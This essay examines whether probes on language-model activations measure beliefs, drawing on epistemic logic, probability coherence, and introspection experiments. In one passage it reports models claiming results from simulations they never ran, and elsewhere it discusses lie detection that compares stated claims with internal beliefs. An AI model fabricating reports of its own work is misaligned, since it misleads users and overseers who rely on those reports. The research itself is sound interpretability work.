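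Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites. This is weaker evidence against a single line than it seems, because each classifier also had to exclude the "neither" sentences. Suppose that true sentences lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" sentences at (0, 3). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites on one line. But if we define each class's direction as its average minus the average of the other two classes, the direction for "true" is (1.5, −1.5) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1.5), which are at right angles. The result may therefore show only that the "neither" sentences lie off the line, which would still justify a third class.

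The method only partly avoids the assumption about labels. Its "true" and "false" labels still come from reference works, and some of the real medicines and towns may be as unfamiliar to a small model as Staakess. Conformal prediction doesn't help with this, because its guarantee concerns agreement with the labels, not with the model's beliefs.

Because the names are invented, a probe could also recognise the "neither" class by detecting unfamiliar names rather than a lack of belief. A well-informed model might reasonably believe that no city called Staakess exists and reject the statement about it, in which case "false" would be a fair report of its view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented examples need checking against more natural ones, and suggest using events from after a model's training. A sentence about who won a recent election between two well-known politicians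 would contain no unfamiliar names, and a model trained before the vote would have no record of the result.

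## Logical consequence and degrees of belief

The distribution axiom, B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ), connects different statements, while the consistency axiom only compares a statement with its own negation. Together with necessitation, the rule that everyone believes the theorems of the logic, the distribution axiom makes Zoe logically omniscient, meaning that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Yet a single application of the axiom, such as her inference that the museum is shut because it is Monday, seems harmless.

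### Believing every consequence

Suppose ψ follows logically from φ.

1. φ → ψ is then a theorem.
2. B(φ → ψ). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. Bφ → Bψ. This follows from line 2 by distribution.

If ψ needs two premises, φ and χ, the theorem is φ → (χ → ψ), and applying distribution twice gives the same result. The argument works for any number of premises. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic therefore believes that 8,051 is not a prime number, even if they have never tried to factor it. (It is 83 × 97.)

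This is correct for a formal system, since arithmetic proves everything that follows from its axioms, but it is plainly false of people. Hintikka knew this and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, first replied that someone who accepts some axioms and denies a distant theorem is not irrational, but that their denial is "indefensible". Critics objected that the fault lies in the person's limited reasoning, not in what they deny. Hintikka later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that a limited reasoner fails to notice. If Zoe has not ruled out a world in which 8,051 is prime, she does not believe that it is composite. However, unless the impossible worlds are restricted, this repair allows any set of beliefs.

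A probe that gives high scores to φ and to φ → ψ but a low score to ψ may still be measuring the model's beliefs correctly, because the model may not have inferred ψ.

### Explicit and implicit belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which a reasoner actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Implicit belief is logically omniscient by design. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither.

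Let m be "it is Monday" and s be "the museum is shut". The conditional m → s means "not m, or s". In a situation that makes m both true and false, m is true and so is "not m, or s", even if s is not. Zoe can therefore explicitly believe m and m → s without explicitly believing s. Her explicit beliefs are still closed under some inferences. If she explicitly believes φ, she also explicitly believes "φ or ψ" for every ψ, so on Mondays she explicitly believes "it is Monday or quarks have spin one-half" even if she has never heard of quarks.

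Fagin and Halpern dealt with this in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* by requiring people to be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. In awareness logic, explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. If X stands for explicit belief, B for implicit belief and A for awareness, then

Xφ ↔ Bφ ∧ Aφ

Being aware of some statements does not make someone aware of their consequences, so explicit belief is not closed under consequence either.

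A forward pass is one run of a text through all of a model's layers. A probe on a single pass can read explicit belief at most, because the activations hold only what the model has computed so far. Awareness logic describes this better than Levesque's logic does, provided that Aφ means "the model can work out whether φ is true within one pass". Awareness in the everyday sense is guaranteed, because researchers must give the model any sentence they probe, and the model then processes every concept in it. But the layers do not always provide enough steps to work out whether the sentence is true. A model may therefore implicitly believe that 8,051 is not prime without believing it explicitly.

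Tying awareness to computation also makes the theory testable. If researchers could choose the awareness set freely, they could explain away any missing conclusion by saying the model was unaware of it. Levesque's remaining closure rules can also be tested. The rule for "or" already looks doubtful for a single pass, since Bao and colleagues' probes performed worse on "or" than on "and".

### Commitment within a budget

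A model's commitments include whatever it can derive from what it stores. "Can derive" needs a limit, or a model would be committed to every consequence of what it stores. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's stored knowledge as a set of formulas, Γ, and examines whether Γ entails a given answer. Because a model's answers vary, the paper represents the model as a mixture of views with different probabilities and considers the probability that the entailment holds. This allows for a model that is undecided between views, but each view is still logically omniscient.

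Konolige's 1984 thesis, *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, offers a better starting point. It gives a believer a stock of sentences and some rules of inference, which may be too weak to derive every consequence of those sentences. For a language model, we can instead limit the amount of reasoning, letting Cₙφ mean that the model can reach φ from what it stores while writing at most n tokens.

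Formal proofs show how such a limit changes the distribution axiom. If a proof of φ → ψ has m lines and a proof of φ has n lines, one can write one after the other and add ψ as a last line. Counting lines instead of tokens, this gives

Cₘ(φ → ψ) → (Cₙφ → Cₘ₊ₙ₊₁ψ)

The conclusion may need a longer proof than either premise, so distribution can fail at any fixed limit on proof length. Necessitation fails too, because some theorems have only proofs longer than the limit. GL doesn't account for proof length, so it describes the case with no limit.

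A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps. When a model writes out its reasoning, it reads each token back in and can build on earlier results. A model that can't factor 8,051 in one pass might try the primes in turn until it finds that 83 divides it. This doesn't change its weights or anything it stores, but "8,051 is not prime" is now among its commitments at the larger budget. A probe might also score the sentence higher after the written factorisation than before.

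A language model is only roughly like a proof system, because it may withdraw an earlier conclusion when it reasons for longer, whereas adding lines to a proof never removes a theorem. Under the definition of Cₙ, the model could then be committed to both φ and ¬φ, which GL allows but KD45 rules out. Models can also draw conclusions from false claims they have stored, as when they used implanted facts in multi-step estimates.

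In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured what extra computation adds. In their game ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein from a series of experiments. The prompt gives the starting probabilities of eight invented protein classes, the exact chances that govern the experiments, and the results so far. Bayes' rule determines the new probability of each class from this information, so the prompt already implies the right answer.

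- **Without reasoning**, every model fell far behind an ideal Bayesian player. By the end, the gap between the probabilities they gave to the correct class was more than 30 percentage points.
- **With reasoning**, the newer models computed the probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player.
- **In a harder version** that has no exact formula, the models recognised that they needed a simulation, but often reported the results of one they had never run. When Gemini-2.5-Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

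The prompt supplied the premises, so the experiment shows the effect of a larger budget but does not show that the model can derive conclusions from knowledge stored in its weights. Whether the Python result counts as the model's own commitment depends on whether the tool counts as part of the model.

### How premises change a probe's score

Reasoning affects a probe by adding text before the sentence being scored. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this effect with single premises. They told the model that a statement such as "Four children are playing in some water" was a correct or incorrect description of a picture, then recorded the probe's score for a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". A second dataset used school science questions, with scientific facts as premises and proposed answers as hypotheses.

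The table gives average scores for difference-of-means probes on Llama-2-7B, trained on examples whose premises were called correct.

| Before the hypothesis | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting premise, called correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Supporting premise, called incorrect | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicting premise, called incorrect | 0.49 | 0.23 |
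| Contradicting premise, called correct | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The scores depend heavily on the premises. Scores from probes trained without premises depended on them less, but still averaged 0.71 on the science questions after supporting premises and 0.31 after contradicting ones. Schouten and colleagues found no layer in which a probe was accurate but ignored the premises. A probe score therefore always reflects belief in a context, as Yang and Jia's results on momentary beliefs also suggest.

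A model could accept an assertion that a premise is correct or incorrect, or it could rely on its own belief about the premise. If it accepts the assertion, a supporting premise called incorrect should not raise the hypothesis's score above its score with no premise. If it relies on its own belief, calling the premise "correct" or "incorrect" should make no difference. On the science questions, Llama-2-7B mostly accepted the assertions. Calling a premise incorrect removed nearly all of its effect, even though the model could have had its own beliefs about many of these facts.

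On the pictures, the words "correct" and "incorrect" made little difference, perhaps because "incorrect" had little influence on how the model represented the scene. A model that relied on its own view could produce the same result, but this one had no access to the pictures and so had little basis for a view. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo-7B, the later layers of the instruction-tuned version responded more to whether a premise was asserted or denied. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own judgment.

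Random characters also changed the scores. For a logistic probe trained without premises, they changed the score about as much as the real premise they replaced. Training with premises roughly halved this effect. Random characters aren't evidence for or against a claim, so these probes partly measure something other than belief.

To test whether the truth direction plays a part in inference, Schouten and colleagues shifted the premise's activations in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B from true towards false, by the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that it contradicted became more probable.

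This result fits the distribution axiom, which suggests that taking away the belief in a premise should weaken the belief in what it entails. The effect is modest, but the shift changed only the verdict ("correct") and the full stop after it. The premise was still in the context, so the model could use its words without relying on the truth direction.

*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) found that size alone did not make models better at keeping their views consistent as a text grows, but further training on code and mathematics did. The study used multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct, so that a lack of ability could not be mistaken for inconsistency.

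### Credences and the axioms of probability

It is tempting to treat a probe's score as a credence instead of using a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. Credences must obey the axioms of probability:

- P(φ) is never negative.
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if φ and ψ cannot both be true.

The probability axioms imply that P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, and that P(φ) is at most P(ψ) if φ entails ψ. Credences therefore do not avoid logical omniscience, because a believer who obeys the axioms must be certain of every logical truth and recognise every entailment.

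The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be made to lose money. Filbry and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B when exactly one of them must happen. Andrews and Sarkar, in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), measure incoherence by the profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked. In the example above, the opponent stakes half a unit against each event. If A happens, the opponent loses 0.20 on the first bet and wins 0.25 on the second. If B happens, the opponent wins 0.30 on the first and loses 0.25 on the second. The profit is 0.05 either way, so the incoherence is 0.05.

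Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a raw probe score need not be a credence, even when the probe's verdicts match the labels. Researchers often calibrate probes, which means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true. But this fits the scores to the facts rather than to the model's uncertainty. If a model is completely sure of a group of statements and wrong about a fifth of them, a calibrated probe may score them all 0.8.

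Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that if a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a method that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. The same method would also give 0.7 to each of two answers that cannot both be right.

### The threshold rule and the preface paradox

The simplest way to turn credence into belief is to set a threshold t and say that someone believes φ if P(φ) is greater than t. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. If t is at least 0.5, the rule guarantees consistency, because P(φ) and P(¬φ) cannot both exceed t. The rule also gives closure for single premises, since whatever φ entails is at least as probable as φ.

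But the rule violates the distribution axiom. Suppose t = 0.9, and φ and φ → ψ each have credence 0.92. Each is false with probability 0.08, so the credence in ψ could be as low as 0.84, which is below the threshold.

The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, shows how large the effect can become. An author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is

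0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With a threshold of 0.95, the author believes each claim but not their conjunction. With 299 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake also exceeds 0.95, so the author believes all 299 claims and believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, although the author never believes both a statement and its negation. A KD45 believer would also have to believe the conjunction of the claims, which contradicts the belief that at least one is false.

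The author's credences are perfectly sensible, so researchers should not expect a probe with a cut-off to satisfy the distribution axiom over many premises. A fairer test uses the scores themselves. The improbability of a conclusion, 1 − P, can be at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. For the two premises at 0.92, this sets a minimum of 0.84 for ψ. For 100 premises at 0.99, the sum is 1 and there is no minimum at all. (Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the distribution axiom by asking for more than a high credence.)

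Choosing the threshold t is a separate problem. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes that divide probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and counted a statement as a belief if "true" got the largest share. They then set t to the lowest such share among the model's beliefs, which can be little more than a third. A statement with 0.4 for "true" and 0.3 for each of the others would count as believed, though in everyday terms that is closer to a guess.

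### Do models' probabilities obey the axioms?

Several teams tested this in 2026, mostly on models' outputs. Matta and colleagues presented the CoherenceBench tests at ICML. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability instead of text. Only Dies and colleagues worked with activations.

| Study | Source of the probabilities | Result |
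|---|---|---|
| Matta and colleagues | Outputs: share of 16 sampled answers that agree | Higher confidence on a two-step question than on its supposedly easier second step in 31% of cases |
| Li and colleagues | Outputs: Jev's probabilities, and Qwen's in two forms | P(φ) + P(¬φ) missed 1 by 0.064 on average for Jev, and by 0.293 or 0.122 for Qwen |
| Filbry and colleagues | Outputs: forecasts that the models stated | Incoherent in over half of most sets of tests across separate chats, but in 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro within one chat |
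| Dies and colleagues | Activations: calibrated probes on 12 models | At most 0.21% of pairs exactly coherent, but typical distances from coherence of only 0.015 to 0.062 |

A violation in the outputs may come from the method of extracting the probability rather than from incoherence in the model's beliefs. Qwen's two results come from the same model and questions, but one uses the probability that its next word is "yes" and the other uses the probabilities it writes when asked. On average, the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 0.264 less than 1 with the first method and 0.054 more than 1 with the second.

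The first method also strayed furthest from the probability axioms but broke the consistency axiom least often. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, which KD45 allows, and accepted both in only four, which KD45 forbids. Jev accepted both in 31 pairs, and Qwen's written probabilities did so in 47.

Jev's probabilities were less coherent with three options than with two. When Li and colleagues asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to apply, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average rather than 1. But even perfect coherence would not prove insight, since a system could achieve it by always giving each label a probability of one third.

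The 31% in CoherenceBench probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. The second step supplies the director's name and asks only for the birthplace. Matta and colleagues assume that this step can't be harder than the full question. But a model might confidently name the wrong director and know that person's birthplace, then become unsure when told who really directed the film. Its confidence would fall because it had learned something new, which is not incoherent. Agreement among sampled answers may also fail to measure credence, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced the mismatch between its confidence in a two-step answer and its confidence in the separate steps from 0.244 to 0.144, as one would expect if some of the incoherence came from too little computation.

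Filbry and colleagues' comparison of answers within one chat and across separate chats matters most for probes. A model can fit new answers to its earlier ones within a chat because the earlier ones are part of its input. That input is missing across separate chats, and the incoherence there suggests that the model has no single standing set of credences. Researchers normally run each sentence through the model separately before probing it, which is like opening a new chat for every question.

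Even so, Dies and colleagues found nearly coherent probe scores. They read the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" for a statement P, for another statement x and for the conditional "Given x, P". They then calculated the average change needed for these nine numbers to fit a single probability distribution in a three-valued logic. In that logic, for example, the conditional can't be more likely to be true than P. The change was typically 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions of words.

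These small distances may be due in large part to how the probes were trained. Dies and colleagues trained the conditional probe on labels derived from the same three-valued logic, so a probe that reproduced those labels accurately would give nearly coherent scores whether or not the model had coherent credences. They describe the scores as estimates of the model's support for a statement, not direct observations of a unique hidden credence. A harder test would be to train a probe only on simple statements and then check its scores for conditionals and conjunctions, because the probe could not learn from the labels how its scores should fit together.

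## Does a model that believes something also believe that it does?

The consistency and distribution axioms relate a model's beliefs about things like cities and museums to one another, while the introspection axioms relate those beliefs to its beliefs about itself. Under positive introspection (axiom 4, Bφ → BBφ), a model that believes that Riga is in Latvia also believes that it believes this. Under negative introspection (axiom 5, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ), if a model has no view on where Staakess is, it believes that it has none.

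### Belief, self-belief and report

A model believes φ (Bφ) if it has an internal state that represents φ as true. It has a self-belief (BBφ) if it has an internal state that represents "I believe φ" as true. If it writes "I believe φ", that is a report. The axioms concern only belief and self-belief, but most experiments on introspection measure reports.

A model's reports of its own beliefs are weak evidence that it believes it has them, because language models learn from text in which people often describe their own beliefs. A model could write "I believe that Riga is in Latvia" without having any internal state about its beliefs.

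A model can also have an internal signal that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked the model whether it detected an injection. The model nearly always said no, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate of reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

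### How a probe could test the axioms

A direct test of axiom 4 would apply one truth probe to two sentences.

1. Train the probe on ordinary true and false statements, and choose a cut-off above which a score counts as belief.
2. Score many statements φ, such as "Riga is in Latvia", and keep those above the cut-off.
3. Score "I believe that Riga is in Latvia", placed in the model's own turn of a conversation so that "I" refers to the model.
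4. Count the statements for which φ scores above the cut-off and "I believe φ" scores below it. Each is an apparent violation of axiom 4.

A test of axiom 5 would take each statement φ that scores below the cut-off and then score "I do not believe φ". The table shows the expected scores if both axioms hold and the probe measures belief.

| Statement φ | φ | not φ | "I believe φ" | "I do not believe φ" |
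|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | high | low | high | low |
| Riga is in Peru | low | high | low | high |
| Staakess is in Marbate | low | low | low | high |

A probe could get every score right in the two rows about Riga even if it ignored the words "I believe". Such a probe would fail only on the row about Staakess, where "I do not believe φ" should score high even though "not φ" scores low. Axiom 5 therefore gives the more informative test.

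A failure would be harder to interpret, because probes trained on plain statements often transfer badly to negated ones and may transfer badly to sentences about belief too. A chat model might also represent "I believe φ" as false because it was trained to treat AI systems as having no beliefs.

No published study appears to have run this test. The closest is *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). It gave models prompts that contradicted facts they had stored, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France, and measured how strongly the layers favoured each answer. It then sorted these measurements into three levels and asked the models to predict the level from examples.

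Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the task does not require introspection. They trained simple classifiers on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These classifiers were right 50–57% of the time, compared with 42–54% for the models. The levels may largely reflect how common the names are, which a model could learn without access to its own beliefs.

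### The words "know" and "believe"

A model can also mishandle the word "believe" for reasons unrelated to introspection. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) presents KaBLE, a benchmark that includes prompts in which a user writes "I believe that p" and then asks "Do I believe that p?". "I" refers to the user, and the answer is always yes. When p was false, models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the believer was someone else, such as Mary.

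The published version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. The drop was only 1.6% for third-person beliefs. The models often corrected the user's mistake instead of answering the question, so they probably understood the word "believe" well enough.

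The prompt contains the answer to each of these questions, so a model could answer them all correctly without having any beliefs about itself. A low score would not show that the model violates axiom 4 either.

### Williamson's margin for error

Even a perfect test might find exceptions to positive introspection. Williamson argues that the principle fails for knowledge, because knowledge requires a margin for error. *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows* (Tarnowski, 2026) gives the example of someone who glances around a library and judges that it has fewer than 1,000 books. If there are 999, the judgement is true only by luck, because the person would have made the same judgement if there were one more book. But they could know that there are fewer than 2,000.

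Suppose Zoe is looking at an unmarked dial that shows a probe's score, rounded to two decimal places. The score is 0.80. She can see that it isn't 0.50, but she can't distinguish neighbouring positions such as 0.50 and 0.51.

1. Zoe knows that the score is not 0.50.
2. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows the limits of her eyesight. If the score were 0.51, she would not know that it isn't 0.50.
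4. From lines 2 and 3, she infers that the score is not 0.51, and so she knows this too.

Zoe can now repeat the reasoning with 0.51 in place of 0.50 and rule out 0.52. After 30 rounds, the reasoning implies that she knows the score is not 0.80. But the score is 0.80, and nobody can know something false. Williamson concludes that line 2 is wrong, so people can know something without knowing that they know it.

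One could instead deny that each inference gives Zoe knowledge, or challenge the margin for error. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and does not support the conclusion once it is stated properly. Other critics say the margin depends on an implausibly strict demand that knowledge be safe from error, or on the kind of reasoning that "proves" one grain of sand is a heap. Srinivasan defends the margin against these objections in *Are We Luminous?*.

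The argument about the dial does not work for belief. With "believes" in place of "knows", line 3 would require Zoe to accept that if the score were 0.51, she would not believe that it isn't 0.50. She has no reason to accept this, because beliefs can be wrong.

However, the argument threatens Stalnaker's strong-belief principle, Bφ → BKφ. If Zoe believes that she knows whatever she believes, and accepts the margin for knowledge, she can rule out 0.51, 0.52 and every other score up to 1.00. She can also see that the score is not below 0.50, so her beliefs contradict each other. Tarnowski therefore rejects this principle along with positive introspection for knowledge.

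Williamson has a more general argument that applies to self-knowledge of belief. Imagine a row of 50 states of a model, in which the probe's score for φ falls from 0.99 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01. Count any score above 0.50 as belief. Suppose that knowing about one's own beliefs also requires a margin, so that if the model knows at one score that it believes φ, it still believes φ at the next score down. At 0.51 the model believes φ. If it knew this, it would also have to believe φ at 0.50, but it doesn't. So at 0.51 it believes φ without knowing that it does. (If the boundary of belief is vague, one starts at 0.99 and works down the row until the model would have to believe φ at a score where it plainly does not.)

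Tarnowski replies that a margin makes sense for eyesight but need not apply to knowledge of one's own beliefs. On the "transparency" account, which the philosopher Alex Byrne developed from an idea of Gareth Evans, people answer a question such as "Do I believe that it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain, not by looking inward. If they do not observe their beliefs, there is no inexact observation that would need a margin. Tarnowski therefore accepts that people know what they believe (Bφ → KBφ). Axiom 4 follows, because people believe whatever they know.

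If a language model works out "I believe φ" from φ in this way, it could satisfy axiom 4 without monitoring its activations. If it does monitor them, we should expect errors close to the cut-off, so a fair test would use statements with scores well above it. Axiom 5 is harder to satisfy by transparency. When Zoe considers whether it rained in Lima yesterday, she gets no answer and must then recognise that she has none.

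### Probes for "I know the answer"

The closest experimental evidence on axiom 5 comes from probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. They added an output to the model and trained the whole model, including this output, to predict the share of correct answers. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". The table gives the AUROC for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

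| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to stories. P(IK) also depended on the context. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

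These results might show only that the model can recognise hard questions. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's P(IK) therefore carried some information about that model's own abilities, but the differences were small.

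P(IK) is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model could answer correctly about three-quarters of the time by picking numbers at random. Their training also changed the whole model, so it may have created the ability it was meant to measure.

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, avoided this problem by leaving eight models unchanged and training a logistic probe on their last-layer activations. To find where the probe's signal comes from, they blanked out the tokens naming the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the original activation at one place in the network at a time. They tested whether each restoration brought back the same share of the probe's confidence as of the model's probability for the right answer. This rule usually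 explained more than 60% of the variation in the model's probabilities. When they removed one component at a time instead, a similar rule explained a median of 33%.

Teplica and colleagues conclude that largely the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the signal of uncertainty, and call this "uncertainty introspection". But the result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the probe measures how strongly an answer is forming. A weakly forming answer would then give a low score even if the model lacked the representation that Axiom 5 requires, "I do not know this".

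### Testing reports against internal states

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares 21 open models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. The tests used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A direct measure compared the probabilities of the two sentences. A second measure used the model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?".

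Both measures usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random starting point. They found no such advantage on 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed.

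This is good evidence that the answers did not draw on privileged access to the probabilities. It is weaker evidence against axiom 4, because the questions were about English, not the model's beliefs. A model can have two conflicting sources of information about grammar and still have accurate beliefs about what it believes.

In experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal state and then asked the model about the change. To get a vector v for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations, h′ = h + αv, injects the concept. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

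Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

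Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes without relying on the model's earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love", and not just from an impulse to say "love". This last requirement is the closest to self-belief, but Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that models meet it. The experiments also use concepts such as "bread", which is not a statement that a model could believe. Even if a model detected these concepts perfectly, that would show only that it can register some of its internal states, not that it registers its beliefs.

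In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected injections in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model apparently detected that something was unusual without being able to tell what it was.

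Some of Qwen's reports were not introspective. At many layers, the injection made it answer "yes" just as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At other layers, it reported its own injections more often than another model's, but even at those layers, one setting led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the process in Gemma3-27B. Features just after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The base model, which has had no chat training, output "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

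The study also removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. This raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's reports can therefore seriously understate what it detects internally, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found.

### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires both privileged access, meaning that the input alone cannot reveal the right answer, and a "second-order" representation of another internal state. Detecting a disturbance is not enough, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large could also detect injections without representing any of the system's own states. Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition but does not show whether the model meets the second.

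To see what the reports track, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. This suggests that the models detect unusual states in general, whether these come from the prompt or from an injection.

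It does not show that the models lack self-belief. Singh and colleagues point out that a system could represent its own states accurately without knowing what caused them. Their second condition also requires more than axiom 4, which does not specify how a self-belief arises. A model that always moved from φ to "I believe φ" by transparency would satisfy the axiom even without a special mechanism for inspecting its activations.

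### Which uses need introspection

Detecting a lie requires only a first-order belief. If a model says φ while its activations show that it believes ¬φ, a lie detector can compare the two whether or not the model has any belief about what it believes, so the detector needs neither introspection axiom.

A model that has to flag its own ignorance needs something like axiom 5. If it has no view on where Staakess is, it must respond to that lack by saying "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. Developers can avoid this requirement by attaching a P(IK) probe and withholding answers with low scores, so that the probe replaces the model's belief about its own ignorance.

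Axiom 5 does not help a model recognise its confident mistakes, because a model that believes a misconception has no missing belief to report. To recognise the mistake, it would need negative introspection for knowledge (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ), which Stalnaker's system can't include without ruling out false beliefs. A P(IK) probe might still catch some of these mistakes, because it learns from labels that mark which answers were wrong, and the model has no such labels when it answers.

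## Justification and stability, or what would make a true belief knowledge

Labels that mark wrong answers can teach a probe to recognise some confident mistakes. They do not help with answers that are right by luck, because a lucky answer gets the same label as one the model knows. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out how the model formed its belief, which a truth probe does not measure.

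### A right answer by the wrong route

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have good grounds for a true belief but lack knowledge. Zoe is in this position when she believes there is a hen in the yard because she hears a recording of clucking, while a silent hen sits there.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for language models. A model may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored Lindgren's birthplace or because it predicts "Sweden" for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name.

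A strict Gettier case needs stronger evidence than a name. Suppose a model learned about Lindgren's birth only from an online biography that confuses her with Selma Lagerlöf, another Swedish author. The biography says Lindgren was born in Sweden because Lagerlöf was. The model has a source for its belief, but the belief is true only because the two authors come from the same country.

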